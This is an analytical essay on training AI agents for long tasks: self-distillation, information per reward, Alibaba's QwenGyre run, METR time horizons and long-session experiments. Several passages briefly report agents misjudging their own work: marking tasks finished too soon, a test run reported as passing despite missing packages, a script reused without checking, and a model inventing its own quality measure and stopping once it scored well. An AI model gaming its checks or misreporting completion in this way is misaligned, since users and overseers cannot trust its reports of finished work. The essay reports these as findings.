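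The worked solution made the teachers better at solving problems, but they still missed most errors in the student's work. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, the teacher's success rate rose from 1 to 64 per cent. When Qiu and Agarwal showed teachers the start of a solution that already contained an error, the teachers recognized the error in only 13 to 26 per cent of cases, even with the worked solution in view.

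A few bits can also account for much of a teacher's advantage. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue from partway through its failed attempts. The model reached a correct answer 37 per cent of the time without help, 61 per cent when it could see the final answer, and 77 per cent when it could see the whole reference solution. The final answer, which is usually very short, thus accounted for 24 of the 40 percentage points of improvement. But the student never sees the answer when it works alone, so it may learn little from a teacher that relies on the answer.

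### When the checker returns only pass or fail

Without written feedback, self-distillation has to rely on the model's own successful attempts. Shan, Guo and colleagues argue in *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) that this does not work when a question has several correct solutions. Each solution in the prompt produces a different teacher, and the student that minimizes the loss is a weighted average of these teachers.

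Suppose one successful program sorts a list and another uses a lookup table. After the student has written the first lines of the sorting version, the teacher given the lookup version may still push it towards a lookup. The average can therefore favour a mixture of the two that matches neither program.

The researchers added this kind of loss to GRPO in five ways, which scored between 34.4 and 39.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 39.6 for GRPO alone. They then used the teacher's disagreement to set only the size of each token's update, and used the verdict to set the direction. This method scored 43.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Across five benchmarks in maths, code and agent tasks, it averaged 47.4 per cent, compared with 39.4 for GRPO.

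These results don't show that self-distillation always fails with pass-or-fail feedback. In Shan and colleagues' matched comparison, SDPO slightly beat GRPO, scoring 41.5 per cent, when it was restricted to the model's successful attempts. Their proof applies to a student that has fully minimized the loss, and training may improve the model well before that point. But since both methods received no outside information except the verdicts, the gains must come from using the verdicts better.

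### Feedback that fits the attempt

A complete solution can be poor feedback because it differs from the student's work even where the student was right. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a complete solution with a critique that followed the student's own steps. A larger model wrote the critique from the reference solution and the student's attempt, copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones.

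| Training signal | Average accuracy over 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with GRPO | 19.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% |
| Critique that follows the student's steps | 35.8% |

In the examples examined, the reference solution produced negative advantages across almost the whole of each attempt, even one that was entirely correct. The critique produced them mainly around the mistake. The steps that the critique copies from the attempt add little information except that they are correct, so the critique probably contains less new information than a full solution and is still more useful for training.

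The evidence is thin. The test set had 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each run's best point on that same set. The critic also had 32 billion parameters, while the model it helped had 1.7 billion, so part of the gain may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that reference solutions are the least transferable kind of extra context, and lists execution feedback among the kinds that have helped.

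Extra context causes another problem because the student cannot see it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that training cannot remove the part of the teacher's behaviour that depends on this hidden text. Suppose the teacher has seen whether an answer is 7 or 12, but the two are equally likely given what the student can see. The student's best prediction is 50 per cent for each, which leaves a loss of 1 bit at that token. The remaining gradient then pushes the student to memorize which hidden answer goes with each question.

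Teachers sometimes reveal the hidden text outright. In examples from *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a model with private notes continues a solution by proposing to "go back to the private reasoning DAG", a diagram the student has never seen. These problems may explain why, according to *DemoPSD* (2026), SDPO's performance peaks early and then declines.

### A better teacher can make the student worse

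Imitating the teacher can lower the student's reward even if the feedback makes the teacher better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, using a choice between an excellent response, a mediocre one and a bad one. The numbers below illustrate the effect. The last column shows the student after it has moved a tenth of the way to the teacher in log-probabilities, as it would in an idealized step on SDPO's loss.

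| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 55% | 8.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 69.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 15% | 44% | 22.4% |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.555 | 0.43 |

The teacher gives the mediocre response such a low probability that the step takes a lot of the student's probability away from it, and much of that goes to the bad response. The reward therefore falls at first, although a student that fully matched the teacher would earn a higher reward than before.

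DistIL, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, instead averages the loss over the tokens the teacher would choose. A small step then moves the plain probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's, which would raise the average reward in this example to about 0.46. DistIL adapts DAgger, an older technique in which an expert advises the learner in the situations the learner itself reaches.

They also object that SDPO compares the student and the teacher one token at a time. An early choice can look harmless but lead to a position where the two disagree badly, and the token-by-token gradient doesn't penalize that choice for the later disagreement. In their two-step example, training with this gradient ends with an average reward of 1/3, compared with 2/5 for the full gradient. SDPO's developers had tried the full gradient and found no measurable gain, but their episodes were single answers.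 The difference could matter much more over a long project, where an early decision affects everything after it.

In experiments on four science subjects, DistIL generally beat SDPO and was more stable. In biology, SDPO's results fell sharply after about 100 steps.

### No tests on episodes of hours

None of these experiments trained on episodes that lasted hours. The limit on response length was 8,192 tokens for SDPO, 12,288 for Shan and colleagues, 2,048 for Kara and Ersoy, and 1,024 for Qiu and Agarwal during training. The SDPO paper leaves agents and long tasks to future work.

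Liu and colleagues come closest to long tasks, with agent episodes of 10 to 50 actions. On SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, their method solved 31.2 per cent and GRPO solved 22.1 per cent. They estimate that GRPO needed 3.8 times as much compute as their method in their maths experiments.

*Beyond Timestamps* (2026) describes several newer efforts to adapt self-distillation to long agent tasks. Its own method finds decisions in other attempts at the same task that served the same purpose as the student's decision, and compares the student's decision with those instead of with whatever happened at the same step number.

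Longer episodes should make written feedback more valuable, because each pass-or-fail verdict takes more compute and success is rarer. But they also make the self-teacher's task harder, because it has to connect a short message to one decision among thousands. Teachers that missed most errors in short maths solutions, even when given the full solution, may not be able to make that connection.

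## Alibaba's training run on tasks that last hours

Alibaba has trained a model on episodes that can last more than four hours. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the company built for this and reports a run on Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Over 48 weight updates, the model's score on the NL2RepoBench benchmark rose from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent. The paper gives enough detail to replace some of Ord's guesses with real figures.

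### Building a library from a written description

In each task, the agent starts with an empty folder and a specification, and must write a complete Python library. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) introduced the benchmark, with 104 tasks built from open-source libraries. The specifications average 18,800 tokens. The agent's score on a task is the share of the original library's tests that its version passes, and it never sees those tests. In December 2025 the best agent averaged 40.2 per cent, and no agent passed every test on more than five of the 104 libraries.

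The agent works through a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Alibaba used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Wang and colleagues describe one episode in which the agent made 636 requests to the model while building a toolkit of nine packages. It started helper agents for separate parts, and one of them stopped partway and needed a second attempt. At one point the agent ran 259 tests and the run reported success, although Python could not find four of the packages.

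### The run in tokens and bits

Each update used 32 tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 24,576 | Calculated: 32 × 16 × 48 |
| Tokens per episode, read and written | 700,000 | Given |
| Tokens in the whole run | 17.2 billion | Calculated |
| Tokens the model wrote | – | Not given |
| Elapsed time | 75.42 hours | Given |
| Servers | 192 | Calculated: 4 groups of 48 |
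| GPUs per server | 8 | Not given, assumed |
| GPU-hours | 116,000 | Calculated from the assumed 8 |

(The paper says at one point that its token totals count the context again at every request. That is hardly possible for the 700,000, because 300 requests that each included the specification would already come to more than 5 million. The figure almost certainly counts shared text once.)

If each episode had ended in a pass or a fail, the run could have supplied at most 24,576 bits, or 3 kilobytes. That is one bit per 700,000 tokens, including the specifications, file contents and test output the model read. Ord's similar estimate, less than one bit per million tokens, counts only the tokens a model writes. If the model wrote a seventh of the tokens in this run, which is a guess, it wrote 100,000 per bit. The 700,000 figure is more relevant to how much computing the run needed, since the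 model also has to process what it reads.

During training, however, another Alibaba model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scored the code with independently written tests, so the reward was not a plain pass or fail. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts the maximum information in a graded reward at 32 bits if the computer stores it as a 32-bit number. A score to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values, so it holds at most 6.7 bits.

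| Reward | Bits per episode, at most | Bits in the run, at most | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 24,576 | 700,000 |
| Score to the nearest percentage point | 6.7 | 164,000 | 105,000 |
| Any 32-bit number | 32 | 786,000 | 22,000 |

The middle row is the most realistic upper bound, and the true figure is probably well below it because attempts at the same task tend to get similar scores. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining on 105,000 tokens would supply 315,000 bits. The gap he described therefore exists in this run, but it is perhaps a tenth as large as his agent figures imply.

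The price was still modest. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 116,000 GPU-hours cost about $230,000, or $9.40 per episode. The operation count used earlier gives a lower figure. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which also has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active per token. At eight operations per active parameter for each token and 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, an episode of 700,000 tokens costs $5.30. Neither figure includes the cost of the scoring model or the machines that ran the agents' code.

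The run also used fewer episodes than the two runs on short maths problems used earlier to estimate the cost of training on long tasks. Those runs took 90,000 and 5.3 million episodes, and both produced larger improvements. Still, Alibaba's run shows that training on tasks that last hours does not necessarily require a huge number of episodes.

These tasks may also use fewer tokens than their length in human time would suggest. Neither paper measures how long a programmer would need to write one of these libraries. If it took 40 hours, an episode would use 27 million tokens at the rate assumed above for month-long projects, a million tokens per hour and a half of human work. That is 38 times the actual figure. This comparison overstates the agent's efficiency, because the agent usually leaves some tests failing. Still, the earlier estimate of 107 million tokens for a month's project could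 easily be ten times too high.

### Scoring work that ran out of time

Long episodes often hit a time limit. Scoring every unfinished attempt as zero would discard most of what the model could learn from it.

Suppose four attempts to write a library run out of time, and their code passes 80, 60, 20 and 0 per cent of the tests. If all four score zero for running out of time, the model learns nothing from the group. If the trainer instead runs the tests on the unfinished code and uses the pass rates as scores, the average is 40 per cent and the advantages are +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4.

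Giving every unfinished attempt a zero can also lead training to favour worse work. If the attempt that reached 80 per cent scores zero while a finished attempt scores 50, training makes the better work less likely. The zero would also reward stopping early, which was already a common failure on this benchmark. *NL2Repo-Bench* found that one older Qwen model marked 49 per cent of tasks as finished too soon.

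Alibaba's system therefore keeps the files when an attempt ends and scores them as usual, with no deduction for the timeout. In a run with a smaller model of 122 billion parameters, 6.25 per cent of episodes, or about 1,500 over 48 updates, timed out and still received a score.

If the scoring program crashes, the system runs it again on the same files. If no valid score arrives before the episode's total time budget runs out, the system discards the episode rather than scoring it zero. It discarded 0.87 per cent of the smaller model's episodes this way. Running out of time was more of a problem for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, even with a longer limit. The slowest attempt used up the whole budget on between 23 and 38 per cent of tasks, depending on how one reads the paper. Partial scoring did not save those attempts, which had taken the most hardware time in their groups.

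(An episode that never starts, for example because its software failed to download, gets a placeholder score of zero. That lowers the group's average and so raises the advantage of the other 15 attempts, for a reason that has nothing to do with their work.)

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A count of bits per token leaves out idle hardware time. An attempt's advantage is its score relative to its group's average, so no attempt can contribute to training until all 16 in the group have scores. The smaller model's attempts lasted 1.93 hours on average, but the slowest in each group averaged 2.96 hours. With the larger model, the slowest attempt took at least four hours in 61.1 per cent of the tasks with complete timings.

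Most of the larger model's episodes were probably much shorter than that. The system ran up to 384 at once. If that limit counts whole episodes, rather than only the requests being processed at a given moment, the 24,576 episodes must have averaged no more than 1.2 hours each to finish in 75.42 hours.

Wang and colleagues compare their system with two common ways of sharing GPUs between generating episodes and training on them. In the first, which they call Colocate, all the GPUs generate episodes, then all of them switch to training. They cannot switch until the last episode ends, so most of them sit idle near the end. The second, Async, permanently assigns some GPUs to each job. Training can then start while other episodes are still running, but the training GPUs sit idle whenever too few groups of episodes are complete.

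Giving Async fewer training GPUs does not solve this. In a test with the smaller model, Wang and colleagues switched half of the training servers to generating episodes, and the first 12 updates took 7.7 per cent longer. Episodes tend to finish in clusters, partly because many hit the time limit together, and the remaining training servers took longer to process each cluster.

Pausing the slow attempts would free their GPUs, but Claude Code gives the trainer no general way to save a session and resume it later. If the model stops answering, Claude Code may time out and the attempt may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's work. Alibaba's system, QwenGyre, leaves Claude Code running and redirects its requests to other GPUs. It divides the servers into cells and switches one cell at a time to training, once the remaining cells can handle every unfinished attempt and enough groups are ready.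 If each of the large run's four cells could handle 96 attempts, one could start training when 288 attempts were left and another when 192 were left. With the smaller model, a cell took 8.5 seconds to switch to training and 3.5 seconds to switch back.

| Training run | Speedup over Async | Speedup over Colocate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion parameters, building libraries | 1.78 | 1.21 |
| 122 billion, building libraries | 1.42 to 1.53 | 1.36 to 1.47 |
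| 122 billion, changes to existing software | 1.57 | 1.61 to 1.82 |
| 122 billion, command-line tasks | 1.38 to 1.43 | 1.81 to 1.85 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 1.85 times faster than Colocate and 1.78 times faster than Async, come from different runs. With the largest model, Async needed 134.55 hours for the same 48 updates and Colocate needed 91.47. The gain over Colocate was small with this model because so many tasks ran almost to the time limit, which left few cells free to start training early. On the assumptions above, Async would have cost about $410,000 instead of $230,000, so a poor schedule can nearly double the cost per bit even when the tokens are the same.

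### Training on old attempts

The large run updated the model every 94 minutes on average, although most of its tasks took more than four hours. Rounds must therefore overlap, so the model learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself. Wang and colleagues measure this staleness as the number of updates between the version in use when a task joins the queue and the version that trains on it.

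Staleness depends on two settings. Let φ be the number of extra updates' worth of tasks waiting in the queue, and μ the number of updates the trainer makes before it sends new weights to the GPUs that write episodes. Then

average staleness = φ + (μ − 1)/2

With μ at 3, the three updates in a round use data that is 0, 1 and 2 updates older than it would be from the queue alone, which adds an average of 1. With φ at 0.5, the average age of the data is 1.5 updates. A longer queue keeps more hardware busy but makes the data older.

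To correct for this, the trainer compares each token's current probability with the one recorded when the model wrote it. It takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole episode, because their product could be unusably large. If 100,000 tokens each became 0.5 per cent more likely, the product would be about 10²¹⁷. The trainer skips an above-average attempt if the mean exceeds 1.005, and a below-average one if it falls under 0.995, because the model has already moved far enough in the intended direction. A skipped attempt may have taken hours of computing and has no effect on that update. The paper does not report how often attempts were skipped.

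Wang and colleagues tested the smaller model with an average staleness of 1 and of 1.5. In each case QwenGyre's training scores were similar to those of Async and Colocate, so its speed did not make learning worse. But all three methods had the same staleness, so the comparison does not show how staleness itself affected learning. The staleness measure also leaves out changes during an episode, when new weights may arrive and different versions of the model may then write different parts of the same attempt.

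### Histories that branch

When the record of an agent's work becomes too long for the model's context, the harness replaces it with a summary. Helper agents start with their own contexts, so a single episode produces many overlapping histories. The toolkit episode had ten histories, containing 1,347 distinct messages. Written out separately, the histories contain 1,716 messages, so training on each in full would process 369 duplicates.

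QwenGyre stores the histories as a tree and trains on at most five per episode, starting with the main agent's. Text shared between histories counts only once towards the loss. Each token's weight depends on the episode as a whole, so an agent can't increase an episode's influence by starting more helpers.

In a test with the smaller model, training on five histories gave the same training scores as training on all of them and used 25 per cent less computation. Training on one used 59 per cent less but gave lower scores and a noisier gradient. Every history is assigned the episode's single advantage, even that of a helper that did its part well in a poor attempt. The run used a graded score, without step-by-step credit or training on written feedback.

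### Replacing the live web

Some waiting comes from services outside the data centre. Agents that answer research questions may search the web more than a hundred times per attempt, usually through a commercial service that charges for each search and limits how many it accepts. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, says that one training run can generate about 10 million searches. Ai2's projections use a limit of 300 searches per second. At that rate, a run can complete at most three 100-search attempts per second, however many GPUs it has.

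In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues avoid this by downloading the pages in advance. Their system writes research questions from a collection of documents, predicts what an agent is likely to search for, and fetches those pages once. The agent then trains on the local copy. The average time spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per episode to 0.8, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52.

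The saving from training on the local copy did not reduce what the agents learned. When the researchers tested the agents on the live web, those trained on the local copy scored 38.2 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for those trained on the live web and 27.5 per cent for the untrained model.

Faster searches make each episode cheaper and quicker, but they add no bits to the final score. The 233-fold reduction applies only to time spent waiting for searches, so whole episodes sped up by much less. Alibaba's agents have less to gain from this approach because they already run their code on machines the company controls, and nobody can record in advance the results of programs the agents have not yet written.

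### What 48 updates can show

The run shows that reinforcement learning can improve a leading model on projects of this length in about three days. Qwen 3.7-Max's tests supplied the reward during training, but the benchmark used the original libraries' tests, so the model did not improve merely by learning to exploit its training scorer.

The size of the improvement is less certain. If a typical task's score has a standard deviation of 20 points across repeated attempts, the difference between two single runs of the 104-task benchmark has a standard error of 2.8 points. A gain of 6 points is about twice that, so it is probably real, but the true gain could be 3 points or 9. The large model's training scores also rose similarly under all three schedules, which makes a lucky run less likely.

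The score of 58.5 per cent is the average share of tests passed, so the share of libraries that pass every test may be far lower. The 48 updates are too few to show where the gains would end. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 per cent on the same benchmark, so there is room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues do not report whether the model improved at anything other than building libraries. They trained the smaller model on command-line tasks and on changes to existing software, but in separate runs for which they report only the speed. The paper therefore neither supports nor contradicts Ord's prediction that reinforcement learning produces narrow gains.

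Evidence from other training runs suggests that some of the benefit would carry over to other tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes supervised fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model on 10,947 recorded attempts by Qwen3.8-Max to build libraries. The model gained 22.6 points on NL2RepoBench, which tests that skill, and between 1.3 and 6.8 points on four other tests of software and command-line work. The average gain on those four was about a fifth of the gain on NL2RepoBench. If the same ratio held for Alibaba's run, its model would gain little more than one point on other tasks, which would be hard to detect.

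That model learned by imitating a stronger one, but Chen and colleagues trained DR Tulu 2 with reinforcement learning alone, first on general web search and then on science and finance. Its scores also rose on research benchmarks outside those subjects. These benchmarks all still test searching and reading, so the result shows that a skill can carry over to new subjects, which is a much weaker kind of generality than Ord had in mind.

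## Long tasks learned without long training episodes

Alibaba trained its model on episodes that lasted hours because it wanted the model to do tasks that take hours. Training would cost much less if a model could learn to do long tasks by practising on short ones. The cost formula assumes that every bit of information comes from a full-length episode, which is right only for the bits a model cannot learn from anything shorter.

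In the earlier example, a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and so passes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. A pass-or-fail result on the whole task provides 0.0007 bits. If the task is split into ten-step pieces, the model passes 90 per cent of them, and each result provides 0.46 bits for a hundredth of the compute. The short pieces therefore provide about 65,000 times as much information per step. If practice on them raises reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, the model will pass the whole task 37 per cent of the time without having attempted it in training.

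This works only if step 900 requires the same skill as step 9. In real work, later steps depend on a long history, which includes the model's own earlier mistakes and whatever notes it made.

### Using more compute than in training

A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a task in training might gain nothing from a larger allowance when people use it, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman (2026), in the essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second case compute extrapolation. The term also covers other resources, such as the number of agents that work on a task together.

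To keep outliers from setting the limit, N, Tillman puts it at the 99th percentile of training compute, meaning that tasks using N or less each account for 99 per cent of the run's compute. If a company trained on thousands of tasks at 10¹⁷ FLOP each and one at 10²¹, the maximum would be 10²¹, even though the model would learn very little from that one task. The exact percentage doesn't matter to him, as long as almost all the learning happens below N. In the earlier example of 90,000 million-token episodes at $8 each, the remaining 1 per cent would pay for about eight month-long episodes.

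Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains below it. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at compute C is the number p for which

performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent at N, and the curve predicts 60 per cent at ten times N. If the model scores 55 per cent, its slope there is 0.5. If it still scores 50 per cent, it has no compute extrapolation.

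A high ceiling would reduce the cost of training. With a ceiling of 100, a model trained on million-token episodes could use 100 million tokens, about what the earlier estimate allowed for a month-long project. The company would pay $8 per episode instead of $860. But a model can keep improving and still not finish the project, so the saving also depends on the slope.

Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving at about their training limit. He believes companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects progress in managing long contexts and coordinating many agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. He suspects that in many cases the ceiling is already 1,000 or more, or does not exist.

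The claim about recent models is hard to check, as he acknowledges, because outsiders don't know how much compute each task used in training. Without N, nobody can calculate a ceiling or a slope. If a new model keeps improving up to 100 million tokens, it may have extrapolated from much shorter episodes, or the company may have trained it on episodes of that length.

### Tasks of a working week

METR keeps the best public record of how long a task models can complete, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and METR takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as a function of task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

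| Model | METR's measurement | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last row comes from a November 20 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months from a report in The Information. The figure is presumably also for a 50 per cent success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

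Individual horizon estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the suite then had few long tasks, and many of their human times were guesses. In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

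Some doublings of the time horizon represent less progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not explain the recent doublings.

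At the earlier rate of a million tokens per hour and a half of human work, a task at the one-week horizon (40 hours) takes 27 million tokens, and one training episode costs about $210. A run of 90,000 such episodes would cost $19 million, which a leading company can easily afford. So companies may have trained on week-long tasks directly, or their models may have learned from shorter ones. METR's measurements fit both explanations, but they rule out the claim that training a model to do a week's work is too expensive, because somebody has already done it within an existing budget.

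Part of the growth may come from better harnesses rather than from training. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A harness that summarizes old material can also let a model with a short context complete a long task.

One detail in METR's data supports learning from short tasks. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips at each step were the main problem, nearly every task would have had mixed results. The consistent failures suggest that GPT-5 often lacked a particular skill, which a company might be able to teach in an episode much shorter than the task.

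### Forty tasks without a reset

Open experiments have an advantage over METR's data because the researchers know how long the training episodes were. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested whether skill at single tasks survives in a long working session. Agents solved up to 40 software problems from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, one after another. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over between problems, and a summary replaced older history when the context filled up. Each problem and its tests were the same as in the ordinary benchmark, so the researchers could compare every result with a fresh attempt at the same problem.

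Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well in long sessions as in fresh ones, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average across three sets of tasks. Average success rates don't show the whole decline, however. GPT-5.4's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

All three models worked less on each task once they had a history, and some of their shortcuts were bad. In GAIA2, a second set of tasks, agents act as personal assistants on a simulated phone. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then saved it and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. On the software problems, every model did worse with a larger context window containing up to 900,000 tokens of raw history than with summaries, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell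 15.1 points below its score in fresh sessions.

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 9,600 assistant tasks similar to GAIA2. Training on full sessions of 20 to 50 tasks would have taken too much compute, so they used a lighter method called Seq-RL. They ran the untrained model through a series of tasks until it had about 100,000 tokens of history, and saved that state. The model being trained then continued from the saved state for six more tasks. Eight continuations started from each state, and the run went through the data three times, so each saved history was used for 24 continuations.

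Each task in a continuation has its own score r, and its training reward also depends a little on what follows:

R = 0.85 · r + 0.15 · (average score on the later tasks in the same continuation)

An agent that leaves behind a faulty script therefore loses some reward, though adding this term improved results only slightly. The researchers also tried each ingredient separately and tested the results on the software problems, which were not part of this training.

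| Training on assistant tasks | Fresh session for each problem | One long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, starting fresh | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions, which is the clearest evidence against the assumption that step 900 is like step 9. Adding a saved history to single-task training cut the loss from 21.9 points to 6.3, almost as far as Seq-RL did, without requiring full-length sessions. The model also carried over what it had learned to sessions of up to 40 tasks, a larger context window than it had trained with, and a different kind of work. Compared with single-task training with a history,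 training on six tasks in a row mainly reduced the number of output tokens, by 21 to 41 per cent. The model trained this way also kept testing its work in long sessions, using 2.7 turns per software problem on tests, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model.

The training rewards also show how little a count of bits can predict. On single tasks the average score started at 0.537 and rose by 3 per cent over the run. On the same tasks after a long history it started at 0.232 and rose by 91 per cent, to 0.443. If we treat these scores as pass rates, a verdict on a single task provided nearly a full bit at the start, and a verdict after a long history provided only 0.78. The model learned far more from the verdicts with fewer bits, because it had more left to learn. (An average near one half can also hide many tasks that the model always passes or always fails, which provide nothing.)

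This result comes from one fairly small model, and the gains of 2 to 5 points on the assistant tasks themselves are within or close to the margin of error. A session of 40 separate problems is also not a long task in METR's sense. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In Froger and colleagues' sessions, the model gets a score after every problem, so it never has to learn from a single score for days of work. The experiment shows that models may need practice at working with a long history, but not how well they learn to carry out one large plan.

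### Examples of long work

A company can also give the model long examples to imitate instead of verdicts. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* with TerminalHorizon, a system that generates command-line tasks based on professional work in 25 fields.

Automatically generated tasks often turn out shorter than intended because the supplied files already contain the hard part of the solution. TerminalHorizon therefore tests each task on an agent that did not help build it. If the agent was supposed to write a core function but only had to change one number in an existing one, the system removes the function and tests the task again. A second stage extends finished tasks with new requirements that build on the earlier results.

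The system produced 1,535 tasks. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice, and the researchers kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. These averaged 52.8 turns, while tasks from nine earlier collections averaged between 4 and 16 under the same conditions. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept attempts raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6 to 55.8 per cent. Its pass rate on an office automation test rose from 5.5 to 17.2 per cent, and its scores on five maths and reasoning tests also rose slightly.

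In a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher passed half the time, and the filters removed only 7 per cent of all attempts. If that pass rate held throughout, at least two fifths of the training examples came from attempts that failed their final check. A policy gradient would have pushed the model away from those attempts, while fine-tuning taught it to imitate them. The model still improved a great deal, probably because it learned general working habits, such as testing a result before building on it, more than solutions.

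The examples also seem to work better than a much larger number of short ones. Another group trained the same base model on 327,200 examples from a collection called RST, whose tasks take about 11 turns, and the model scored 49.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On these figures, TerminalHorizon used less than a twentieth as many turns in total. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the main reason for the better result.

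But longer examples are not always better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each example the model had to imitate. Models trained only on short openings tended to stop too early, while models trained on very long stretches tended to continue when they should have stopped. Training on the first 12,000 tokens solved more tasks than training on 16,000. The best method began with short openings and then added only continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned high probability. It raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. With half of the long data, it still reached 122 and took 23 per cent less time.

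Zou and colleagues also ran their model for up to 12 hours on open research problems. One problem was to combine depth images from several cameras into a single 3D model. The original Qwen model created its own quality measure, scored well on it, and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model identified that this kind of measure missed surfaces visible only from other angles, devised a better check, and kept revising. Its final score was 27 per cent higher. This looks like the behaviour compute extrapolation requires, but it is a selected case, and the paper does not compare the compute used here with the compute used for each training example.

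The saving depends on having a teacher. Even at Alibaba's $9.40 per episode, 3,070 attempts would cost only about $29,000, but that excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As with distillation, a company that has the strongest model has no better one to copy. It could hire people to record their work, or collect its own model's rare successes at long tasks. The second option would be much cheaper if the model had good compute extrapolation, because it could use extra compute to finish tasks longer than any it trained on. Those attempts could then serve as examples for its successor. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to imitate the results of its own search.

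### Work that is hard to judge

Extra compute helps only if the model can assess its own progress. Tillman therefore expects extra compute to improve results further in mathematics and computer security than in work where small improvements are hard to recognize. Rewards are also easiest to supply in fields like the first two. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

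METR's November update included some tasks of the other kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, where none of six models did the organization's own work to the standard expected of employees.

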